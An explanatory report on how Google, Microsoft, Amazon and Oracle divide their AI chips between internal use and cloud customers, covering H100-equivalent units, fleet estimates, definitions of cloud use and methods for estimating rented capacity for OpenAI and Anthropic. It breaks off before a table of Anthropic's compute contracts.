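# How hyperscalers divide AI chips between their own work and cloud customers

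## Who owns AI chips and who uses them

Most of the computing power used for modern AI is in data centers owned by a few large technology companies. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle buy specialized chips by the hundred thousand, keep some for their own research and products, and rent out the rest to cloud customers. Some of those customers are also competitors. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic, which develops AI models that compete with Google's. Of the four companies, only Google has publicly said how it divides its AI computing between its own work and cloud customers, and it gave only a rough fraction. Outsiders have to estimate the split for the other three.

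### What the chips do and what a hyperscaler sells

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in AI models, many of them at once. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. They are expensive and use a lot of power. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from the research organization Epoch AI, gives a release price of $34,000 for Nvidia's H100 in 2022 and a power draw of around 1,000 watts for a single chip at full load. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025. Leaders of most major AI companies have still said that they want more than they can buy, so for now, giving a chip to one user leaves another without it.

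Developers use AI chips for training and for inference. Training creates a model by processing a huge body of text or other data and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit that data well. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s. Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. Unlike a training run, inference continues for as long as people use the model, and it grows with the number of users. Developers also need chips for research, meaning the many experiments that come before a large training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and half for inference. Much of the hardware can do either job, so its owner has to choose how to use it.

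A hyperscaler is a company that owns very large data centers. The term usually covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Meta. All of these except Meta run a major cloud business, which sells customers remote use of its computers. AI customers can buy this in two main ways. They can rent accelerators directly, as Elon Musk's company xAI did in 2024 when it trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 of Oracle's H100s. At $2 per chip per hour, a plausible price for the time, a cluster that size costs about $350 million a year. They can also pay for a model's output and leave the chips to the cloud company, which is called hosted inference. The large clouds offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic this way, along with models that anyone may download.

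### Counting in H100-equivalents

A plain count of chips would mislead, because accelerators differ so much in speed. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e). The conversion takes the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that suits AI work, and divides it by the speed of one Nvidia H100:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

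Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the peak speed of Amazon's Trainium2 as 1,299 trillion operations per second, against 1,979 trillion for the H100, so each Trainium2 counts as 0.656 of an H100. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, or roughly 920,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100e.

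The H100 serves as the unit mostly for convenience. It was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and "a million H100s" is easier to picture than a total of operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that major labs now use the 8-bit format widely for both training and inference. Another format would usually give similar ratios between chips, since halving the number of bits tends to double a chip's speed.

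A more serious weakness is that the unit measures only arithmetic. Chips also differ in memory capacity, memory speed and software reliability. Epoch AI considers the conversions most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is typically the bottleneck. They can be quite inaccurate for inference. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reports that the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold over a year, while its capacity for agentic inference, the running of models that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. Two fleets of a million H100e each may therefore differ considerably in how many users they can serve.

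### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

Five firms owned 71% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The total was about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), which matches the number of chips shipped only because slower and faster chips happen to average out at about one H100.

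| Firm | Owned fleet, end of 2025 (H100e) | Share of about 20 million | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% | its own TPUs, some Nvidia |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | Nvidia |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12% | Nvidia and its own Trainium |
| Meta (for comparison) | about 2.3 million | 11% | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | Nvidia |

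The rest belonged to many smaller owners. Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips. CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds (newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out accelerators), had around 850,000 H100e, and xAI had about 550,000.

No public register records who has which AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates most of the table from sales data. Nvidia has told investors that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data center revenue for most of 2025. Epoch AI divides that half among individual firms using estimates from market analysts such as Omdia, which estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. It then checks the results against each firm's reported capital spending and adjusts them. For 2025, it estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's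 data center revenue, Amazon and Google around 9% each, and Oracle 7% to 8%.

Converting shares of revenue into shares of chips also requires correcting for the lower prices per chip that the largest buyers pay. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, they receive (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d) times as many chips per dollar as the average buyer. With h at one half and d between 5% and 10%, they receive 3% to 6% more chips than their share of revenue would suggest.

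TPUs and Trainium chips are simpler to assign, since through 2025 Epoch AI could credit all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. But Epoch AI has the least confidence in its Trainium counts, which rest on indirect evidence and thin analyst coverage, and it treats Oracle's Nvidia purchases as less certain than those of the other hyperscalers. Google's first place looks secure, because the bottom of its 90% interval, 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e, is still well above the central estimate for Microsoft. Amazon and Meta are too close to rank with confidence, since Amazon's estimate falls within Meta's interval of 1.87 to 2.84 million.

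The table shows ownership at the end of 2025, the latest date available because Epoch AI had not finalized its data for early 2026. The fleets are certainly much larger now. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That equals two-fifths of all the AI computing power Google owned at the end of 2025. Some of those TPUs may have gone to other customers, since Broadcom had planned to begin selling TPUs to companies besides Google, including Anthropic, in 2026.

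### Why owners and users differ

OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable AI models but own almost none of the hardware they use. They do not appear in the table because Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that provides them. In 2025 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. At the end of that year OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e, more than Oracle owned in total, and Anthropic had access to about 1.2 million.

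A lab inside a large company, by contrast, has to share the company's chips with other users. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, belongs to the world's biggest owner of AI chips, but it shares them with Google's search and advertising systems and with Google Cloud's outside customers. Meta Superintelligence Labs shares Meta's chips with the software that picks posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI's central estimates put OpenAI slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in available computing power at the end of 2025, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that either may have led. The two were close even though Google owned some 5 million H100e and OpenAI owned almost none.

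Ownership figures can also understate the capacity a firm can use, because they exclude what it rents from others. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers, and Meta has signed contracts to rent from Google and CoreWeave.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI computing power running at the end of 2025. Frontier developers are the organizations that train the most capable general models. The rest of the computing power probably went to weaker or freely downloadable language models, to recommendation systems, and to AI for images, biology and robotics. Hyperscalers' cloud customers are therefore a much wider group than the two or three best-known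 ones.

### Owned, running and allocated

Tracing AI chips from their owners to their users requires three separate counts, and mixing them up causes much confusion.

The owned fleet is every accelerator a firm has bought, whether or not it is running yet, and the table above counts chips this way. Epoch AI derives the numbers mostly from the revenue of chip sellers, who book a sale when they deliver the hardware. They often deliver it to a company that assembles servers, and the finished machine reaches the firm that will use it some time later.

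A firm's operational fleet is the chips it has installed and switched on. Other chips may be waiting for servers, a finished building or electricity. In early 2025, many of Nvidia's new GB200 systems reportedly stood idle for months because their racks overheated. Epoch AI has little direct evidence on these delays, so it estimates the number of running chips from how many buyers had acquired earlier. If installation takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of December are those acquired by the end of September. On that assumption, about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. If installation takes two quarters, the figure is 12 million.

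The gap is this wide because the stock is growing so fast that a few months' purchases make up a large part of everything a firm has ever bought. For Google, Epoch AI assumes that chips take between half a quarter and two quarters to go into service, and estimates that 3.42 million of its 4.98 million H100e were running, or 69%. The 90% interval, 2.62 to 4.55 million, is wide enough to affect any calculation based on this estimate. By late 2025 CoreWeave was putting chips into service within weeks, so Epoch AI estimates that a larger share of its stock was running, about 781,000 of 852,000 H100e, or 92%.

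Epoch AI points out that using a single average delay between buying and installing chips is a simplification. It gives too low a count of running chips when some are installed much faster than others. Suppose a firm's stock grows from 100 chips to 300 in a year, and it installs a third of its purchases immediately and the rest after twelve months. At the end of the year, the original 100 chips and about 67 of the 200 new ones are running, for a total of 167. Assuming that every chip waits a year would give a count of only 100.

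Allocation is the assignment of operational chips to a particular team, product or customer, which determines who can use them. It does not measure how heavily the chips are used. If a developer rents a cluster and leaves part of it idle on some days, Epoch AI still counts the whole cluster as that developer's, because nobody else can use it in the meantime.

The share of a firm's chips that goes to cloud customers depends on whether the total includes all the chips it owns or only those in operation. For example, if a firm owns 4 million H100e, has 3 million running and assigns 1.2 million of those to cloud customers, its cloud share is 40% of the operational fleet but 30% of the owned fleet. An outsider who applied the 40% to all 4 million would estimate that cloud customers have 1.6 million H100e, a third more than they do.

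## What counts as internal use and what counts as a cloud customer

Two analysts who agree on how many chips a firm runs can still disagree about how many serve cloud customers. Chips that train the firm's next model are clearly in internal use, and chips that an outside company has rented for five years clearly serve a cloud customer. But a firm may also sell businesses access to its own model, or run a competitor's model for them on its own hardware, and either could reasonably count as internal or cloud use. In the hypothetical fleet described below, the share serving cloud customers is 50%, 35% or 25%, depending on the definition.

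### Six uses of a fleet

A hyperscaler's accelerators do six main kinds of work:

1. Lab research and training. The firm's own researchers run experiments and train new models. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all have labs that build large general models. Epoch AI considers the labs at Google and Meta much more advanced than the other two, and presumes that they use much more computing power.
2. Consumer products. The firm runs finished models for the public, as Google does in its Gemini chatbot.
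3. Search, advertising and recommendations. Models rank search results and choose which ads and posts people see. This can take a large part of a fleet: some industry commentators guessed in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs.
4. The firm's own models sold to businesses. Companies pay Google to build Gemini into their software, or buy Gemini subscriptions for their staff.
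5. Outside developers' models hosted for businesses. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, sells the output of Anthropic's Claude models, which run on Amazon's chips.
6. Rented chips. An outside company gets the use of the accelerators themselves and decides what to run on them, as xAI did with Oracle's H100s.

Some work fits more than one category, such as the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, which are both a consumer product and part of search. This overlap doesn't affect the cloud share, because both uses are internal. The main disagreements are about how to classify models sold to businesses.

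### Three tests

One definition counts work as outside use if the firm's cloud division charges a customer for it. Advertisers pay Google for ads, not computing, so the chips used to select ads count as internal. So do the chips behind consumer Gemini subscriptions, because Google Cloud sells to businesses. Gemini for businesses, hosted Claude and rented chips count as outside use. This definition is closest to the companies' own accounts, which list cloud sales separately.

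Another way is to classify chips by whose model or work they run. Gemini then counts as internal use even when a bank pays for it, because the model is Google's and the bank supplies only the questions. Hosted Claude and rented chips still count as outside use. This test is useful for measuring how much of a firm's hardware supports its own AI and how much supports its competitors'.

The strictest test counts chips as internal if their owner could move them to its own lab tomorrow without breaking a contract. Hosted inference counts as internal under this test because the cloud company chooses the hardware. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that customers of Amazon's Bedrock never see which chips they are using. Amazon's cloud chief said in November 2025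 that Trainium chips already handled more than half of the text that Bedrock's models processed and generated. Chips count as outside use only if they are rented as committed capacity, meaning that a contract prevents the owner from taking them back. Chips rented by the hour don't qualify, because they return to the owner almost at once.

Under such contracts, Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, according to the share-sale filing covered by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If many of them left, Anthropic would still owe the money, but it could use the rented chips for research instead of serving customers. Amazon could not take those chips back for its own lab before the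 contract ended.

The table applies the three tests to an invented firm that has 1,000,000 H100e running.

| Use | Invented fleet (H100e) | Who gets the bill | Whose model or work | Who can reassign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab research and training | 250,000 | internal | internal | internal |
| Consumer products | 150,000 | internal | internal | internal |
| Search, advertising and recommendations | 100,000 | internal | internal | internal |
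| Own models sold to businesses | 150,000 | outside | internal | internal |
| Outside models hosted for businesses | 100,000 | outside | outside | internal |
| Rented chips (under contract) | 250,000 | outside | outside | outside |
| Outside total | | 500,000 (50%) | 350,000 (35%) | 250,000 (25%) |

The drop from 50% to 35% comes entirely from the firm's own models sold to businesses, and the drop from 35% to 25% comes from the outside models it hosts. A firm that does little of either will get almost the same share under any of the tests. Oracle comes close, since Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that it earns almost nothing from selling model output. The choice of test matters much more at Amazon, where they estimate that Bedrock brought in 37% of the cloud division's AI revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 9% a year earlier.

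The reassignment test is based on what a firm is legally free to do, which may be more than it could do in practice. If Google moved the chips behind its business subscriptions to its research lab, it would have to turn away paying customers. So an outside share of 25% doesn't mean the other 75% is available for training.

### Gemini sold through Google Cloud

Google's cloud business includes most sales of Gemini to companies, according to Epoch AI. A question someone asks Gemini through a personal account therefore counts as internal use, while the same question asked through an employer's subscription counts as cloud use, even though both could run on the same model and chips. Google says about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. That figure follows the billing definition, so the share that runs other companies' models and work must be smaller than half.

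Training also complicates the distinction. Google Cloud receives the revenue when a business pays for Gemini, but Ontiveros and colleagues note that Google books the cost of training the model under a separate heading, "Alphabet-level activities". They argue that this makes Google Cloud look more profitable than it is. Spending under that heading was $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $3.0 billion a year earlier. Training affects chip counts in a similar way, because all three tests count the chips that train Gemini as internal even though cloud customers pay for the result. If an analyst assigned part of the training to the cloud business, in proportion to how much customers use the model, the cloud share would be higher than under any of the three tests.

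### OpenAI and Anthropic models on other firms' clouds

When Microsoft sells access to an OpenAI model, or Amazon sells access to Claude, the hardware arrangement is much the same. The cloud company owns the chips, runs the model on them and bills the customer. This counts as outside use under both the billing test and the model test. But the money moves very differently in the two cases, and that affects whose computing the chips appear to be doing.

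Until April 2026, OpenAI received 20% of Microsoft's revenue from selling OpenAI's models and paid nothing for the chips. Microsoft (2026) then announced that it would stop paying OpenAI a revenue share. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that the share had applied to OpenAI products that Microsoft resells on its cloud, and that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in exchange for ending the payments. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue, up to a cap, through 2030.

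Anthropic records the full price of Claude sales through Amazon as its own revenue. It then pays Amazon for the computing, plus a share of the revenue. Anthropic reportedly gives its cloud partners about half of what is left after the cost of running the model. The table shows how $100 of sales is divided under each arrangement, assuming the computing for Claude costs Anthropic $40.

| From $100 that a business pays | OpenAI model sold by Microsoft, before April 2026 | The same, since April 2026 | Claude sold through Amazon |
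|---|---|---|---|
| Developer records as revenue | $20 | $0 | $100 |
| Developer pays for computing | $0 | $0 | $40 |
| Developer pays as a revenue share | $0 | $0 | $30 |
| Developer keeps | $20 | $0 | $30 |
| Cloud company receives, before its own costs | $80 | $100 | $70 |

Accountants choose between these treatments by identifying the principal in a sale, the party that controls the customer relationship and has to deliver the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and the cloud company as its agent. OpenAI has recorded only its own share of the revenue from some partner sales. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna says that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about who the principal is.

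The choice greatly affects reported revenue. In October 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion. The earlier figure of $70 billion had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that recording only its own share would cut Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%, while OpenAI put the cut at about a quarter. Epoch AI suggests the estimates differ because OpenAI may have subtracted the cost of the computing as well as the clouds' share of the revenue.

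In estimating how many chips each developer uses, Epoch AI assigns chips to the developer that pays for them. It includes the chips behind hosted Claude in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them, but excludes the chips Microsoft uses to host OpenAI's models from OpenAI's total. Including those chips might raise OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 by as much as about 25%, from 1.7 million H100e to just over 2.1 million. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI allowed for an increase of as much as 50%.

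The number of chips behind hosted Claude is also uncertain. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in revenue shares in 2025. If those payments were 20% to 40% of sales of hosted Claude, the sales came to between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue. Because most of Anthropic's computing that year went to research and training, Epoch AI concludes that hosted Claude used only about 10% of the total, which would be about 120,000 of Anthropic's 1.2 million H100e. At the top of the sales range, that number would be nearly twice as high.

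Following the accounts has the drawback of putting two similar sets of chips in different categories. A count based on control would probably treat them alike, since neither developer can clearly move the chips to its own research. Microsoft decides what runs on its Azure cloud. Amazon probably has the same freedom with Bedrock because, as Ontiveros and colleagues explain, no five-year contract guarantees payment for that capacity. Amazon accepts the risk of weak demand in return for higher margins.

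The April 2026 agreement has also made the model test harder to apply to Microsoft. OpenAI developed the models, but Microsoft has a license to use them through 2032 and no longer shares the revenue when it sells them. Ontiveros and colleagues distinguish between a cloud company that distributes someone else's model and one that owns a model or can use it freely, whose finances resemble an AI lab's. Microsoft is now much closer to the second kind. If the invented firm had a similar license for all the outside models it hosts, an analyst could reasonably count those 100,000 H100e as running its own models, and the outside share by that test would fall from 35% to 25%.

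### Chips that a hyperscaler rents from someone else

Hyperscalers also rent chips from other companies. ABI Research's *Hyperscalers Tap Neoclouds to Run Internal AI Workloads* (2025) describes a $17.4 billion contract under which the neocloud Nebius supplies computing to Microsoft's internal AI team for model development. For Nebius this is cloud use by all three tests, because it bills an outside customer, the customer's models run on the chips, and Nebius cannot take them back early. For Microsoft it is internal use, so anyone reporting a share has to specify whose fleet it describes.

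It also has to specify whether that fleet includes rented chips. Suppose the invented firm rents another 200,000 H100e from a neocloud and gives them to its lab. It still bills outside customers for 500,000 H100e, which is 50% of the chips it owns but only 42% of the 1.2 million it controls. If it rents those extra chips to an outside customer instead, the outside share of the chips it controls rises to 58%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* avoids the problem by counting only the chips a firm owns.

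According to ABI Research, CoreWeave already provides computing to OpenAI through Google's platform, with CoreWeave billing Google and Google billing OpenAI. Adding up the cloud capacity that each company sells would count the same chips twice. Google also rents its own chips to Anthropic and has a deal to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026. Epoch AI converts the SpaceX GPUs to around 280,000 H100 equivalents.

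### Choosing a unit

Even with a fixed definition and a fixed fleet, the share depends on the unit of measurement. An analyst can measure it by number of chips, electrical power, arithmetic speed in H100e, or dollar value. These measures agree only if internal teams and cloud customers have the same mix of hardware. Their mixes often differ because new chips arrive every year and one group gets them before the other.

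Suppose a hypothetical firm's own teams use 100,000 Nvidia H100s, and the firm rents 100,000 newer GB200s to customers. According to Epoch AI, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, and a GB200 about 2,090 watts. The GB200 is 2.53 times as fast. In August 2025, long-term rental prices were around $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200.

| Unit | Internal: 100,000 H100s | Cloud: 100,000 GB200s | Cloud share |
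|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| Power | 145 megawatts | 209 megawatts | 59% |
| Arithmetic speed | 100,000 H100e | 253,000 H100e | 72% |
| Rental value | $130,000 an hour | $330,000 an hour | 72% |

If the firm gave the GB200s to its own lab and rented out the H100s, the cloud share would still be 50% of the chips but only 28% of the arithmetic speed. A firm can therefore shift most of its computing power between internal use and cloud customers without changing the number of chips assigned to each.

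The last two rows agree because rental prices at the time were almost proportional to speed. Measuring the split in dollars is less dependable than this suggests. Nobody pays rent on the internal chips, so their value has to be estimated. If the firm valued its H100s at what they cost it, and that was half the rental price, the cloud share in dollars would rise from 72% to 84%. Prices also change. Google's deal with SpaceX costs $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than three times the 2025 price for an H100.

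Revenue is an even rougher guide to how chips are divided, because the price of hosted inference includes payment for the model. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Claude on Bedrock brought in around $26 million a year per megawatt in early 2026. A megawatt of GB200s rented out at $3.30 per GPU-hour would bring in about $14 million a year. Dividing Amazon's chips in proportion to revenue would therefore assign too many to Bedrock and too few to the customers who rent chips directly.

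Google says half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, but it has not made clear how it measures that share. Epoch AI notes that the figure could mean half of the power, the dollars, the arithmetic speed or something else.

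## How outsiders estimate the division

Only Google has published a split, so analysts estimate the others from indirect evidence. They usually estimate how many chips an owner has running and how many its largest customers rent. The remaining chips are either used internally or rented to other customers. Epoch AI publishes detailed estimates of this kind, each with a 90% interval, a range that it considers 90% likely to contain the true number.

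### Company statements

When a company announces a share, the calculation takes one step:

cloud chips = running fleet × announced cloud share

Google had the equivalent of roughly 3.4 million H100s running at the end of 2025, so half would be 1.7 million. This assumes that the share and the fleet are measured in the same unit, which Google has not confirmed.

A worse error is to treat a statement about spending as a statement about chips. In early 2025, Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its "core business", which includes recommendation systems, and not to generative AI. Generative AI could still have most of Meta's AI chips, because capital spending also covers things unrelated to AI. Epoch AI gives an example in which AI takes 70% of the total. The core business could then reach 51% with the 30% unrelated to AI plus 21% for recommendation systems. Those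 systems would take only 30% of the AI spending (21 ÷ 70), and generative AI could have the rest.

Nvidia told investors that a meaningful amount of its revenue came indirectly from an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" that bought cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, but Nvidia gave no percentage.

### Power capacity converted to chips

Companies are more willing to disclose electrical power than chip counts. OpenAI has said that it had 1.9 gigawatts (1,900 megawatts) of computing capacity at the end of 2025. The conversion is:

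H100e = power of the computing equipment in megawatts × H100e per megawatt

The number of H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt depends on the chips. A megawatt runs about 690 H100s at about 1,450 watts each. It runs about 480 GB200s, which are each 2.53 times as fast as an H100, or about 1,210 H100e. OpenAI's 1,900 megawatts would therefore be 1.3 million H100e if it used only H100s and 2.3 million if it used only GB200s.

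OpenAI has not published its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales that year, after a delay for installation, and that they stayed in use because OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts. On these assumptions, OpenAI ended 2025 with about three chips of the H100's generation for every two of the GB200's, or about 945 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million H100e. The full model, which also includes some older and less efficient chips, has a central estimate of 1.74 million.

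The 90% interval, 1.25 to 2.19 million, also reflects uncertainty about whether OpenAI's 1.9-gigawatt figure covers only the computing equipment or also includes cooling and everything else in the building. Epoch AI gives the first reading a 90% chance. Under the second, the equipment would get less power, because data centers draw 1.1 to 1.7 times as much as their computers do. At a ratio of 1.7, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low. Rounding matters much less, since an error of 50 megawatts would change the result by less than 3%.

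### A cloud bill divided by the price of a chip-hour

For a developer that rents its chips, an analyst can also start from what it pays:

H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, up from $6.8 billion in 2024. Dividing the 2025 total by the yearly rent per H100e would give OpenAI's average fleet during the year, which was much smaller than its fleet in December. Epoch AI therefore estimates the rate of spending at the end of the year, which was about $24.5 billion a year if spending grew at a constant rate. Its central estimate of the fleet at that point is 1.64 million H100e, which implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e per hour. At the same price, the $16.3 billion would give only 1.1 million.

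The price is the least certain input, because cloud contracts are private and long ones cost less per hour than short ones. The same spending would pay for 2.1 million H100e at $1.30 an hour, or 1.4 million at $2.00. The bill may also include services other than chips. The interval is therefore 1.14 to 2.41 million H100e, wider than for the power method.

The two central estimates differ by only 6%, which is encouraging because one is based on electricity and the other on money. Some of that closeness may be luck, since the same methods gave 384,000 and 506,000 for the end of 2024. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity directly.

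OpenAI's accounts offer a rough check on the estimated cloud bill of $16.3 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft. That is up to $17 billion, so the estimate is about the right size. The payments can't confirm the exact figure, because they probably included Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and left out what OpenAI paid Oracle and CoreWeave.

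### Anthropic and its rival's estimate

The figure for Anthropic's power capacity comes from OpenAI, which estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI was estimating a competitor's capacity from outside, and it had an interest in showing investors a large lead in computing power. When Quartz (2026) covered the memo in April, both companies were considering stock-market listings. Anthropic's share of US business spending on AI had risen to 40%, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%.

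Epoch AI uses the figure but allows for a true value from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used about half of Anthropic's power, at 754 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt, and that Nvidia chips and TPUs used the rest, at about 977. The average is around 865 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, Epoch's central power estimate of 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The chip mix contributes little to that range, because raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the result only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

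Spending data suggest a smaller fleet. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo put its power capacity at 74% of OpenAI's. If its spending grew steadily from $2.5 billion in 2024, it would have reached an annual rate of about $10.8 billion by December 2025. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that would pay for only about 720,000 H100e, which is below the interval. This makes the memo's capacity figure look too high, which is the opposite of the suspected bias, since a rival trying to exaggerate its lead would have understated Anthropic's capacity.

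Epoch AI suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's spending jumped late in the year, because its Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's, or because the two figures use different accounting. Trainium2 also delivers less computing per megawatt than Nvidia's newest chips, so converting power to H100e removes part of the gap.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 before a planned sale of shares, helps to narrow this down. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports from the filing that Anthropic's computing bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter. That leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter, or $13 billion a year. Because spending was rising quickly, the annual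 rate in December 2025 was probably nearer $12 billion. Spread over 1.19 million H100e, that comes to about $1.15 an hour per H100e. That price is low but believable for a fleet with so many Trainium chips and TPUs, so cheap chips could explain most of the conflict.

This calculation conflicts with Kahn's report that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research alone in the first half of 2026. That figure is more than Downing's total, so it probably includes other research costs. Downing's figure fits better with *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), which reports that computing and infrastructure cost 55% of the half-year's $16.3 billion revenue, or about $9 billion.

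Estimates of the chips at individual data centers provide another check. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, had Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi that probably also serves Anthropic had around 200,000 more H100 equivalents. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total of 720,000 looks too low and more than a million looks reasonable.

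The cloud-bill method has since become harder to use. Anthropic's computing costs reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). That was three times the first quarter's bill, but Anthropic wasn't necessarily using three times as many chips, because it had begun renting from SpaceX, possibly at a much higher price.

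### Subtracting the known renters

An estimate of what customers rent can then help to show what an owner has left:

remaining chips = running fleet − chips rented to known customers

SpaceX is a fairly simple case. It bought xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and with it the two Colossus data centers, which Epoch AI estimates had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. Anthropic had rented all of Colossus 1, or about 280,000 H100e, which left around 1.1 million for SpaceX's own lab. But the contract also covers an unspecified part of Colossus 2, so the lab may have had less. Missing a customer always makes this method overestimate internal use, because that customer's chips are counted as internal.

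The result is much less certain for a hyperscaler, because subtraction leaves a smaller number with a larger error. Suppose an analyst estimates that a firm has 3 million H100e running, give or take 500,000, and that its known customers rent 2 million, give or take 400,000. The remainder is 1 million. If the two errors are independent, the error in the remainder is the square root of 500,000² + 400,000², or about 640,000. That is 64% of the remainder, compared with an error of no more than 20% in each original estimate.

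Estimates of the fleet and of customer rentals must also count chips at the same stage, such as owned or running. Subtracting customers' running chips from the nearly 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025 would count about 1.6 million uninstalled chips as internal use.

Estimates are also harder to make when a developer rents from several companies. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e were mainly at Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, but the total doesn't show how many were at each. Owners' financial reports sometimes help. CoreWeave reported that its two largest customers brought in 45% and 20% of its $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI identifies them as Microsoft and OpenAI, respectively. That means OpenAI paid CoreWeave about $400 million that quarter, enough to rent roughly 110,000 H100e at $1.70 an hour. OpenAI may have used more CoreWeave chips than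 that, because some of the capacity CoreWeave sells to Microsoft or Google may also have gone to OpenAI.

### Contracts and backlog

Cloud companies report their backlog, which is the contracted revenue they have not yet earned. Outsiders can use a customer's share of the backlog to estimate its share of the chips. They can also divide a contract's value by its length in years, then by the yearly rental price of a chip, to estimate how many chips the customer uses. Both methods assume that the customer uses the capacity evenly from the day it signs, which large AI contracts rarely allow.

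Anthropic's filing lists its largest computing contracts by supplier. The table gives the terms that Sean and Zinner report, including an amendment of November 2, 2026. The amendment raised Google's minimum, previously about $114.5 billion, and increased the total for the three hyperscalers from $269 billion to $276 billion.

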